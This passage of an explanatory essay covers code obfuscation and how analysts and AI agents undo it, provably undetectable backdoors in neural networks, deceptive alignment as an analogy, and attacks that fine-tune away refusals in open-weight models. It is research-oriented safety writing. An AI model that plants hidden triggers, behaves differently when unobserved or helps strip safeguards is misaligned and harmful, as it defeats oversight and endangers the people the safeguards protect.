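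The dispatcher is the part of the interpreter that reads the next number, and a handler is the code that carries out one action. The attacker doesn't get the table that matches numbers to actions, so they have to work out what every handler does before they can understand the list of numbers. The vendor can also use different numbers in the next release.

Researchers mostly study four tools. The open-source Obfuscator-LLVM adds fake branches, flattens control flow and replaces simple instructions with more complicated ones as it compiles a program. The academic tool Tigress works on source code and offers opaque predicates, mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions and virtual machines. VMProtect and Themida are commercial products built around virtual machines.

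### What the protection costs

In 1997 Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low published a taxonomy of obfuscation techniques, and researchers still use its measures. Potency is how much harder a technique makes it for a person to understand the program. Resilience is how well the technique withstands automatic tools, and cost is the extra time and memory the program needs. Later work added stealth, which is how well the protected code blends in with the rest of the program.

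The slowdown caused by obfuscation is easy to measure. Schloegel and colleagues obfuscated five cryptographic algorithms. Depending on the algorithm and settings, VMProtect made them 1,321 to 15,411 times slower, Themida 203 to 11,695 times, and Tigress 51 to 261 times. *XuanJia* (2026) reports similar figures for newer versions, with slowdowns of up to 36,431 times for VMProtect and a similar product, Code Virtualizer.

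Vendors accept the slowdown because they protect only a few small functions. Schloegel and colleagues used Loki to obfuscate the function that decrypts DVD keys in the media player VLC. The function became about 318 times slower, but it runs only when the disc starts, so the user waits one millisecond longer.

However, protecting only a small part of a program leaves an attacker free to edit the code around it, such as the jump after a license check.

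### How analysts undo it

An analyst who has the program can run it and record every instruction. A trace of the flattened program on a $120 order shows the pieces running in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, which is most of what the flattening was meant to hide. But the trace covers only that input, so the analyst would need to run the program again on an order below $100 to see the other path.

Symbolic execution covers many inputs at once by running the program with unknowns instead of numbers, so that after the first step a has the value b + c. Whenever the program reaches a condition, a tool uses an equation solver to check whether any input could make it true. No input makes b * (b + 1) % 2 == 1 true, so the analyst can delete the fake lines that depend on it. The same method can find license keys: if a program accepts a key x when 3x + 7 = 52, the solver returns 15.

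Bardin (2017) presented a related method for removing opaque predicates and tried it on two samples of XTunnel, malware used in the hack of the Democratic National Committee. The method identified half of the code as fake in less than three hours, without human help.

Obfuscation can make the solver much slower. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) cites a measurement by Sebastian Banescu and colleagues in which the solver took about 7.5 seconds on a representative problem before obfuscation and 438 seconds after flattening and virtualization. That is a 58-fold increase, but the attacker still waits only about seven minutes.

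Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner (2017), in *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, tried to predict such delays. They ran the attack on a large set of C programs, most of them randomly generated, and trained statistical models to predict how many seconds it would take. Their best model was more than 90% accurate for 80% of the programs. The structure of the solver's equations predicted the time far better than the usual measures of code complexity, so code that looks more complicated to a person isn't necessarily harder for the tool.

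Program synthesis lets an analyst work out what a handler does without reading its code. The analyst feeds the handler random inputs and looks for a short formula that gives the same outputs. If 2 and 2 give 4, 10 and 13 give 23, and 16 and 3 give 19, the handler probably adds. It doesn't matter whether the formula inside has three characters or 8,000. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes the approach as immune, in principle, to complexity in how the code is written.

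In *Syntia*, Blazytko, Contag and colleagues (2017) built a tool that does this and tested it on VMProtect and Themida. It found the right formula for more than 94% of the arithmetic handlers. A white paper of the same name reports that the tool also solved 489 of 500 random MBA expressions.

Some of the same researchers then designed Loki to resist their own attack, Syntia. Each of Loki's handlers contains several operations, many of them formulas longer than a single addition or multiplication. Syntia finds only about half of the formulas that have four variables and three operators, and Loki's are usually longer. In a test on 10,000 formulas from each obfuscator, Syntia recovered 19% of Loki's and 68% of Tigress's.

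Loki also did better against symbolic execution, which simplified 18% of its handlers and 31% of Tigress's. Tigress used only 16 different MBA expressions in 7,000 handlers, so an analyst could have simplified all of the expressions with 16 rules. An ordinary compiler optimization that removes useless instructions deleted more than half of the code in VMProtect's and Themida's handlers.

These results come from Loki's designers, who stopped each attack after an hour. They made the attacks easier by locating the handlers for the tools, but they didn't test Loki against human attackers, who they say usually break obfuscation eventually.

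### Few tests with people

*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviews 571 papers on obfuscation and its analysis. Only 20 (3.5%) contain experiments with people, and only seven both present a new technique and evaluate how an opponent might respond to it. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure potency, resilience or stealth, according to the review.

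In experiments with people, the more elaborate techniques don't always work better. In five experiments that Mariano Ceccato and colleagues published in 2014, students tried to understand or attack two Java programs. Renaming identifiers hindered their attacks more than opaque predicates did.

*ShieldedCode* (2026) reports a study in which 12 graduate students and three professionals analyzed 20 functions protected by virtual machines. They succeeded on 67% of the functions protected by VMProtect, in 3.4 hours on average, and on 58% of those protected by Themida, in 3.9 hours. But the paper also gives a time limit of 30 to 45 minutes per function, which doesn't fit these averages, so the hours deserve little weight.

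### Language models and agents

Language models could make obfuscated code easier to reverse-engineer, because they do the tedious reading that obfuscation is meant to slow down. The evidence so far is mixed, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on programs protected with up to six techniques at once. The models had to clean up code that a decompiler had reconstructed from the compiled program. An automatic score measured how closely the result matched the original in meaning.

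On programs obfuscated with fake branches, DeepSeek-R1 reduced the estimated effort of reading the code by almost two thirds. But its version scored 69.4% for keeping the original program's meaning, compared with 71.0% for the obfuscated code, so the cleanup may have lost a little of that meaning. On programs obfuscated with all six techniques, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9%, higher than two smaller models trained for this kind of work. The score is based on features such as function calls and return values, and nobody ran the cleaned-up code, so small differences may mean little.

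A review from April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, cites a finding that flattening and fake branches each reduce the success rate of decompilation by more than 70%. It concludes that agents are likely to fail on obfuscated programs. But besides translating code, an agent can run the program, write a script that undoes one layer, check the result and try again.

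*AI Agents defeat obfuscated JavaScript in 10 minutes* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Code on two obfuscated demonstration files from the obfuscators' makers, with one prompt per file. One of the files used a custom virtual machine and nine layers of defense. The agent recovered readable source code from the two files in 10 and 20 minutes. This is a vendor's account of one run on each file, so it shows that such attacks can work but not how often they do.

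Companies that work on software protection report less one-sided results. Elastic, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a small puzzle program obfuscated with Tigress. It found that the model could defeat various levels of obfuscation, but heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and cost. Promon, which sells protection for mobile apps and so has an interest in the outcome, tested ten models on thousands of samples. It says that obfuscation still works, though unevenly, and that combinations of techniques work much better.

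Early in 2026, a customer of the security company Quarkslab claimed that language models had made obfuscation obsolete, and showed how one had recovered hidden strings from a protected library. *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* (Salim, 2026) describes the tests that followed, in which agents tried to recover strings from increasingly hardened programs. Salim calls the customer's claim "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

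Two larger studies measured how well agents reverse-engineer programs in general, rather than testing obfuscators specifically. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small programs that people had analyzed in an earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the best human analysts, and much faster. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 competition puzzles. On the hard ones, the agents mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what it did, and a larger budget seldom helped. Some successes on the easier set may not reflect reverse engineering, because the models could reproduce answers from the puzzle descriptions alone.

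Size is a more practical limit. In a study of 4,000 real programs, Doria and colleagues found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too long for a model that can read a million tokens at once. The virtual-machine obfuscators VMProtect and Code Virtualizer can make a program up to 234 times larger, according to *XuanJia*. If the text grew in proportion, a 10,000-token function would grow to 2.3 million tokens. Elastic found that defenses aimed at a model's reading limit or its user's budget are cheap to develop.

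Agents don't have to read everything, however. According to a talk at REcon (2026), a reverse-engineering conference, their main advantage is that they can coordinate existing tools across a whole program, not that they understand obfuscated code perfectly. Analysts used to attack one function at a time.

### Fuzzy security or honest delay?

Barak, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, calls the security of today's obfuscators "fuzzy". He contrasts it with that of digital signatures, which come with the exact claim that even someone who can get signatures on any messages they like can't produce a valid signature on a new one. A single forgery would refute this claim. The maker of a product with fuzzy security never states precisely what an attacker can't do. When somebody breaks the product, the maker adjusts it or sells a new one, and customers can't tell whether the new version is better.

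In Barak's view, testing is weak evidence that an obfuscator is secure. He would rather build on a routine that only usually adds two numbers correctly than on a tested obfuscator. If the routine survives many hours of ordinary use, it will probably keep working in ordinary use. An obfuscator that survives the same hours may still fail, because an attacker will deliberately try what the testers didn't think of. White-box cryptography has repeatedly failed in this way. For example, Stanley Chow and colleagues published a protected version of the AES cipher in 2002, and Olivier Billet and colleagues extracted its key in 2004.

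Practitioners would accept much of this, but say their products are meant to delay attackers or make attacks unprofitable. De Sutter and colleagues write that attackers with enough time and resources will always succeed, and that the aim is to make the attack cost more than it earns. *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* describes practical obfuscation as roadblocks that slow attackers down until they give up. In their 2018 talk *Breaking State-of-the-Art Binary Code Obfuscation*, Blazytko and Contag quoted a developer of the 2007 game BioShock who was pleased that it had stayed "uncracked for 13 whole days".

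Obfuscation that only delays an attack can still be worth paying for. Suppose breaking a program takes an expert 100 hours at $100 an hour. Nobody would spend $10,000 to avoid buying one $60 copy, but someone who could sell 1,000 cracked copies at $20 each would double their money. If an agent cut the cost to $100, selling five copies would cover it. Whether the protection is worth buying therefore depends on the cheapest attack anyone could use during the product's life, and the vendor has to estimate that cost before the attack exists.

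Barak's complaint still applies here. The forecasts of Banescu and colleagues show that a claim about delay can be precise and testable, but they cover only one kind of attack. A product that resists symbolic execution well may fall quickly to program synthesis. Vendors could reasonably promise that a named attack will take a certain time on a certain program, but they have much less basis for promising that no other attack will be faster.

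The 2001 theorem supports Barak on one point. The unobfuscatable family shows that no vendor can truthfully promise, for every program, that an obfuscator will hide source code that can't be learned from queries. The theorem doesn't show whether or when a game's copy protection will fail, so it is consistent with a delay of 13 days or of ten years. None of the attacks on commercial products described above uses the trick from the theorem's proof.

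Syntia's success has more to do with the theory of functions that can be learned from queries. A handler that adds two numbers can be learned this way, so even perfect VBB obfuscation of that handler wouldn't stop an attacker from finding out what it does. If the whole program were VBB-obfuscated, the attacker could query only the program and not its individual handlers. Today's obfuscators don't hide the handlers' locations nearly as well. The model in *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) identifies the dispatchers, handlers and other main parts of virtualized programs with 99.8% accuracy, without running the programs.

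## Can a behavior be hidden in the weights of a neural network?

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Computers store weights with a fixed number of bits, so each multiplication or addition is a small circuit of logic gates, and the whole network is a large circuit. An obfuscator for all circuits would therefore work on networks too.

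The 2001 impossibility result also applies to neural networks because they can compute the same functions as circuits. If s is the number of ones among five input bits, ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(s − 3) is 1 when s is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore act as a threshold gate, and networks with a fixed number of layers can compute anything in TC0, the class of shallow circuits made of such gates. If factoring is hard, TC0 contains a version of the unobfuscatable family, so no tool can turn every network into a black box.

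Language models use a kind of network called a transformer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that calculates with limited precision can't compute anything outside TC0 in a single pass, which produces one token. Their proof doesn't show that transformers can compute everything in TC0, so it doesn't settle whether the unobfuscatable family has a transformer version. A model that writes many tokens and reads them back can do more than a single pass allows.

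Training produces a network that is right on most inputs rather than all of them. Bitansky and Paneth showed that general-purpose obfuscation is impossible even if the obfuscated program is allowed some errors. Errors also limit the use of iO, because its guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input. If a company trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, the two results will disagree on some inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Researchers who study hidden behavior in networks therefore often compare training procedures instead of equivalent programs.

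### A loan classifier with a secret

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-back applications. But the company could plant a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the requested amount, and then sell applicants instructions for making the change.

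An honest training algorithm produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that h̃ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time inspector A, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. The inspector could be Sam, who can only submit inputs, or Alice, who has all the weights.

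If secure digital signatures exist, the company can hide a backdoor from Sam in any model. The backdoored model gives a different answer only if the input contains a valid signature. Even if Sam can query both the original and the backdoored model, he can't find an input on which they differ, because he would have to forge a signature. He also can't make a new application that triggers the backdoor after seeing some that the company has altered to do so.

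*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers, with a signature checker that runs next to the network. Its guarantee also holds only against people limited to query access. Alice would see the checker and could delete it.

### Hiding from someone who reads every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues also have two constructions that hide a backdoor from Alice, but only in networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. In the first, called random Fourier features, training adjusts only how the network combines the hidden layer's outputs. The company leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Alice can't detect this even if she sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that Continuous LWE, a version of LWE with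 real numbers, is hard.

The second construction uses ReLU neurons and assumes that Sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of distinguishing purely random lists of numbers from lists that vary slightly more in one hidden direction, which involves only a few positions in the list.

These results also make it harder to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input can't fool it. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test can distinguish one of these classifiers from a backdoored one that someone with the key can fool by slightly changing any input.

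However, a hidden backdoor may give the company that planted it no advantage over anyone else. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the construction based on Continuous LWE, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even more strongly than those the key provides.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses iO to extend such backdoors to a larger class of networks and to language models. iO turns a guarantee against Sam into one against Alice. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models, with which the backdoored ones are compared, must contain obfuscated circuits too. Alice may see that a model contains an obfuscated part without being able to tell whether it is harmless. If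 honest companies don't normally ship such parts, she could reject the model just for having one. iO also requires so much computation that this method is far from practical.

### Networks that somebody has already trained

A proof that a hidden behavior is undetectable has to compare the model containing it with honest models. The comparison is easy when an honest trainer draws the weights at random from a known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in an ordinary trained network.

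Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this problem for trained image classifiers by constructing their own clean reference, a copy of the original network with random noise added to some of its weights. Under certain assumptions about the network and the noise, the copy gives the same answers as the original on almost all inputs. Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling a backdoored network from such a copy is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, even if Alice sees every parameter and knows the general method. Her advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, though the proof doesn't show that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

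They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copies, because these behave like the original and contain no backdoor. This definition is reasonable, but a cautious buyer may not care about it. Vendors have little reason to add noise to a finished network, so if Alice can recognize the noise, she could reject every network that has it.

The experiments suggest a simpler test, which is to measure accuracy. For a network called ResNet-18 and a standard set of small photos, the noisy clean copies were right 86.8% of the time and the backdoored networks averaged 78.3%, so accuracy would separate most of them. The test wouldn't work for the vision transformer, where the clean copies scored 97.5% on the same photos and the backdoored networks 97.3%. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out differences in accuracy in networks of a particular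 size.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix, which turns n numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixels of an image.

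The key is a list of small changes, +1 or −1 for each input number. Adding it to any input gives a different input for which the network's output is almost the same. A system that detects differences between images by comparing the network's outputs would miss the change. Unlike the loan backdoor, the key doesn't let the trainer choose the output. But if standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

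No inspector can reliably tell these networks from honestly made ones, even with unlimited computing power. Such an inspector could find two inputs with almost equal outputs by trying every pair, but this would not be evidence of tampering, because honestly made networks of this kind have such pairs too.

If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a layer that turns a million numbers into a thousand, that is about 3%. Cryptographers wouldn't call this negligible, and a fast test comes close to achieving it by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights. In the paper's demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turns 784 numbers into 256. The formula then gives 57%, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. The paper leaves a precise estimate for such cases to future work.

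A trainer could also reveal the key to prove that they trained a network. Anyone could then run the network on the key and on all zeros, and check that the outputs are almost equal. This resembles a watermark, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof will still work after someone edits the network.

### A defender who sees the trigger

The inspectors so far examine a model before anyone uses it. A defender who watches the model at work has more information, because whoever wants to use a backdoor must eventually submit a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

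1. The attacker chooses a function f from some class, such as small decision trees, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and x\*, each with probability one half, and must tell which it is.

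The defender sees the function's complete code. If the function is a spam filter, for example, the defender has to decide whether a particular email activates a backdoor in the filter.

The trigger has to be random because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger x\* before choosing f, they could make x\* the special input of f and give the backdoored function f\* a different one at random. On x\*, f\* would then output 0, as it does on every input but its own special one. The defender would receive either f with an unrelated random input or f\* with x\*. They could not tell these cases apart, because in both they would see a function with a random special input and a second input unrelated to it.

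With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For functions that test whether a number is at least t, it is 1. Any single number can get either answer, but no such function accepts 3 and rejects 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

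max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. It may seem odd that a rarer trigger is easier to catch, but a function that makes a very rare exception is an unusual member of a simple class.

The defender uses this by learning the function again from examples. Suppose ε is one in a million. The defender runs the suspicious function on 200,000 random inputs and uses the answers to predict what it should output on the input in question. The chance that these examples include any altered answers is at most 20%. The defender repeats this with new examples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. However, large networks have a very large VC dimension, so for them the theorem guarantees a good defense only if ε is extremely small.

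### When the defender has limited time

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the same voting method gives an efficient defense. The defender can sometimes do better by looking at how the function computed its answer.

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 2^−60. The probability that a random input reaches a leaf only after 30 or more bits is at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million. The trigger is random, so in the original tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf within 29 bits. If it also did so in the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits read in both trees. Those inputs make up at least 2^−58 of all inputs, which is more than ε allows. The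 defender can therefore run the tree once and raise the alarm if it reads 30 or more bits.

Assuming iO and one-way functions exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no such defense works for general circuits. They use the puncturing technique, which is also used to prove that published encryption programs are secure. Let f be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one output bit. Once the attacker knows x\*, they build f\* from a key punctured at x\* and the wrong output for x\*, then obfuscate it too.

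Even with the complete code and the trigger x\*, the defender can do hardly better than guess whether the program is f or f\*. If f\* contained the right answer for x\*, it would compute the same function as f, so iO would hide the change. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one is also hidden, because the right answer looks like a random bit to someone who has only the punctured key.

This result may not apply to a single pass of a transformer. TC0 is part of a somewhat larger class, circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and the proof doesn't show that the obfuscated programs fit into circuits this shallow. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for the larger class. Such a defense would need something other than learning from examples, because learning this class is infeasible under a standard cryptographic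 assumption.

Looking for unusual activity inside a circuit isn't enough to detect a hidden behavior. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas that differ on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of values at least one eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't give any gate a rare combination. A defender might still detect the hidden behavior by simplifying the formula first.

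### What ordinary training can produce

The attackers in these theorems write programs or choose random weights with a cryptographic purpose, but many real attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such attackers are limited if the rule that defines a trigger affects training only through the examples' labels.

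Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 labeled examples to train a rule into a network. A defender with 5,000 similar examples, labeled by whether they are triggers, can run the same training and will probably get a network that recognizes triggers about as well as the attacker's. So someone with enough labeled examples can reconstruct any rule that training can install from labels. Training on labels can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, such as a secure signature check.

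Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded with the rule that was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance with the other, which required solving a problem related to learning with errors (LWE).

However, the defender needs examples of triggers and may have none until after an attack. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who write weights directly or control the random numbers used in training, as the attackers in the constructions for Alice do.

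Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns, without any attacker involved, to cooperate when it notices signs of training and behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their iO construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because its weights are hard to understand.

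Even then, the developer has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of training. In the iO construction, a defender who had the unpunctured key could expose the trigger by using the key to check the function's answer.

Given Kaneko's result and these considerations, I think the cryptographic constructions are a poor model of accidents and crude data poisoning. They remain relevant to a buyer who receives a finished network from a capable, dishonest trainer.

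### Removing what nobody can find

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, shows how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. According to Christiano and colleagues, one of the paper's methods uses only queries to the suspicious model and works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial.

For example, suppose the correct answer to x is 3x modulo 101, and a model gives this answer everywhere except on the trigger 20, where it outputs 7 instead of 60. Alice can find the correct answer for 20 without asking the model about 20. She picks a random number, say 45, and asks about 45 and 20 + 45 = 65. The model answers 34 and 94, and she subtracts the first from the second to get 60. Each question on its own is a random number, so it is unlikely to be the trigger, whatever the trigger is.

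This works because the correct answers follow a known pattern, regardless of how the attacker built the model. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for whether a photo shows a cat or whether a bank should approve a loan.

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analyze another defense, adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. The noise can mask the small change that activates a backdoor, but the defender has to know roughly how large that change may be. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Enough noise to stop that backdoor may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

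The bank could also require proof that the company trained the network correctly. The company can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so checking the calculations wouldn't be enough. The bank would also have to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the company. This works if the bank needs the company only for its computers, but it is much harder if the company also decides how to train the network.

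### Hidden is not the same as durable

Alice could also continue training the network on her own data to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature backdoors can survive gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights used in training. But they prove only that Sam cannot detect these backdoors. They leave open whether backdoors hidden from Alice can also be made to survive further training.

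Experiments with further training have given mixed results. Choudhary and colleagues trained their backdoored networks for longer on 1% of the original data. In one network that recognizes traffic signs, the backdoor's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. In two networks that classify small photos, the rate stayed at 99% or more. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Marte Eggen and co-authors reported in May 2026 that another construction withstood several defenses of this kind, but this is experimental evidence, not a proof.

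A separate signature checker can survive further training because the training doesn't change it, as Ngo and colleagues point out for their version. But being separate also makes the checker easy to remove. A backdoor spread through random-looking weights is much harder to find, but it may depend on their exact values and so stop working if Alice changes them for unrelated reasons.

Bogdanov and colleagues' experiments suggest how fragile such a backdoor can be. In a first layer that turns 100 numbers into 10, adding the key to an input changed the layer's output by only 1.6 × 10^−10. The best of three general search methods that didn't use the key found an input change that altered the output by 0.03, almost 200 million times as much. If Alice rounded the weights to 16 bits to save memory, the key would change the output by around 0.007, which is only about four or five times smaller than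 the change found by the best search method. A trainer who expects the rounding might be able to plan for it, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

If the trainer could apply iO to the whole network, it might be hard to disable the backdoor by editing the network without breaking it. But Alice could still train a new network to imitate the old one's answers on ordinary inputs. If those inputs practically never contain a valid signature, the new network won't learn how to respond to one. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training defeats their watermark.

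Alice can do this without knowing whether there was a backdoor, but she needs suitable inputs and enough computing power to train the replacement. The bank in the loan example may have neither the computers nor the expertise, which is why it hired the company.

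## Can a restriction be made to hold in weights the attacker can edit?

Many developers train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon. On their own servers they can add other protections, but these stop working once anyone can download the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the developer of such an open-weight model can't control who has access to it or what its inputs and outputs are. Any restriction therefore has to be in the weights. It doesn't need to be hidden, as a backdoor does. The attacker knows about the refusals and wants to remove them while keeping the rest of the model.

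VBB obfuscation and iO don't help here because both definitions describe an obfuscator's output, and nobody has run an obfuscator on these weights. The attacker holds the original program, so they can read every weight and know how the model combines them.

Nobody can make sense of billions of weights by reading them, but a network's outputs change smoothly with its weights, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the chance of a refusal. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the score w₁a + w₂b is positive, where a and b describe the request. With w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.5 and a = b = 1, the score is 1.3. Lowering either weight lowers the score by the same amount, so an attacker who doesn't know what a and b mean can still lower both weights by 0.7, which brings the score to −0.1 and makes the model answer.

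In a real model, a computer calculates these effects for all weights at once, adjusts each weight slightly, and repeats this with new examples. Each round is called a step, and continuing to train a finished model this way is called fine-tuning. Many users do it for harmless reasons, such as adapting a model to their company's documents. An attacker who wants to crack a license check has to find the right jump instruction first, but one who fine-tunes a model only needs examples of the answers they want.

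The attacker also has a different goal from Alice in the impossibility proof, who wants to learn something about the program she holds. The attacker wants to turn the program into a different one, and may learn nothing about the original while doing so.

Refusal training usually leaves the model's abilities in place. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around them, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behavior. This helps explain why a few steps of further training can undo the refusals.

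### Training a model to resist training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces TAR, a method meant to make a restriction survive fine-tuning. TAR repeatedly simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, then adjusts the model's weights to make these attacks less effective and to keep the model's other answers the same.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions aren't dangerous in themselves, and guessing scores 25%. On the biology part, the original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default, the TAR model's score rose to only 35.2% on average. Models protected with four other methods ended up between 61% and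 66%.

TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated knowledge questions, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a published TAR model with the original code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The original results all fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of each attack scored over 60% on the biology questions, close to the model's score before TAR. An average over many runs can be misleading because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

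Qi and colleagues also recovered much of the knowledge by training on text that TAR was not meant to make the model forget. They suspect that TAR works mainly by disrupting the first few steps of an attack. If so, it does little to stop an attacker who gets past those steps.

The original tests missed other problems with the TAR model. It often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a set of math word problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

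Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims to particular attacks, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with common burglary tools. Such a claim is more precise than Barak's "fuzzy" security, but an attacker with a downloaded model can choose other tools and take as long as they like.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested more attacks. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 40 settings for each combination. It counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74, including for five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct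 with added defenses, one of which used TAR. A convincing answer may still be wrong, so the score doesn't directly measure how much an attacker could do with the model.

The attacker may not need to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that well-known attacks that require no fine-tuning raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, since users can manipulate prompts or the model's internal calculations with far fewer resources.

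### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, the attacker has to teach it to the model rather than uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

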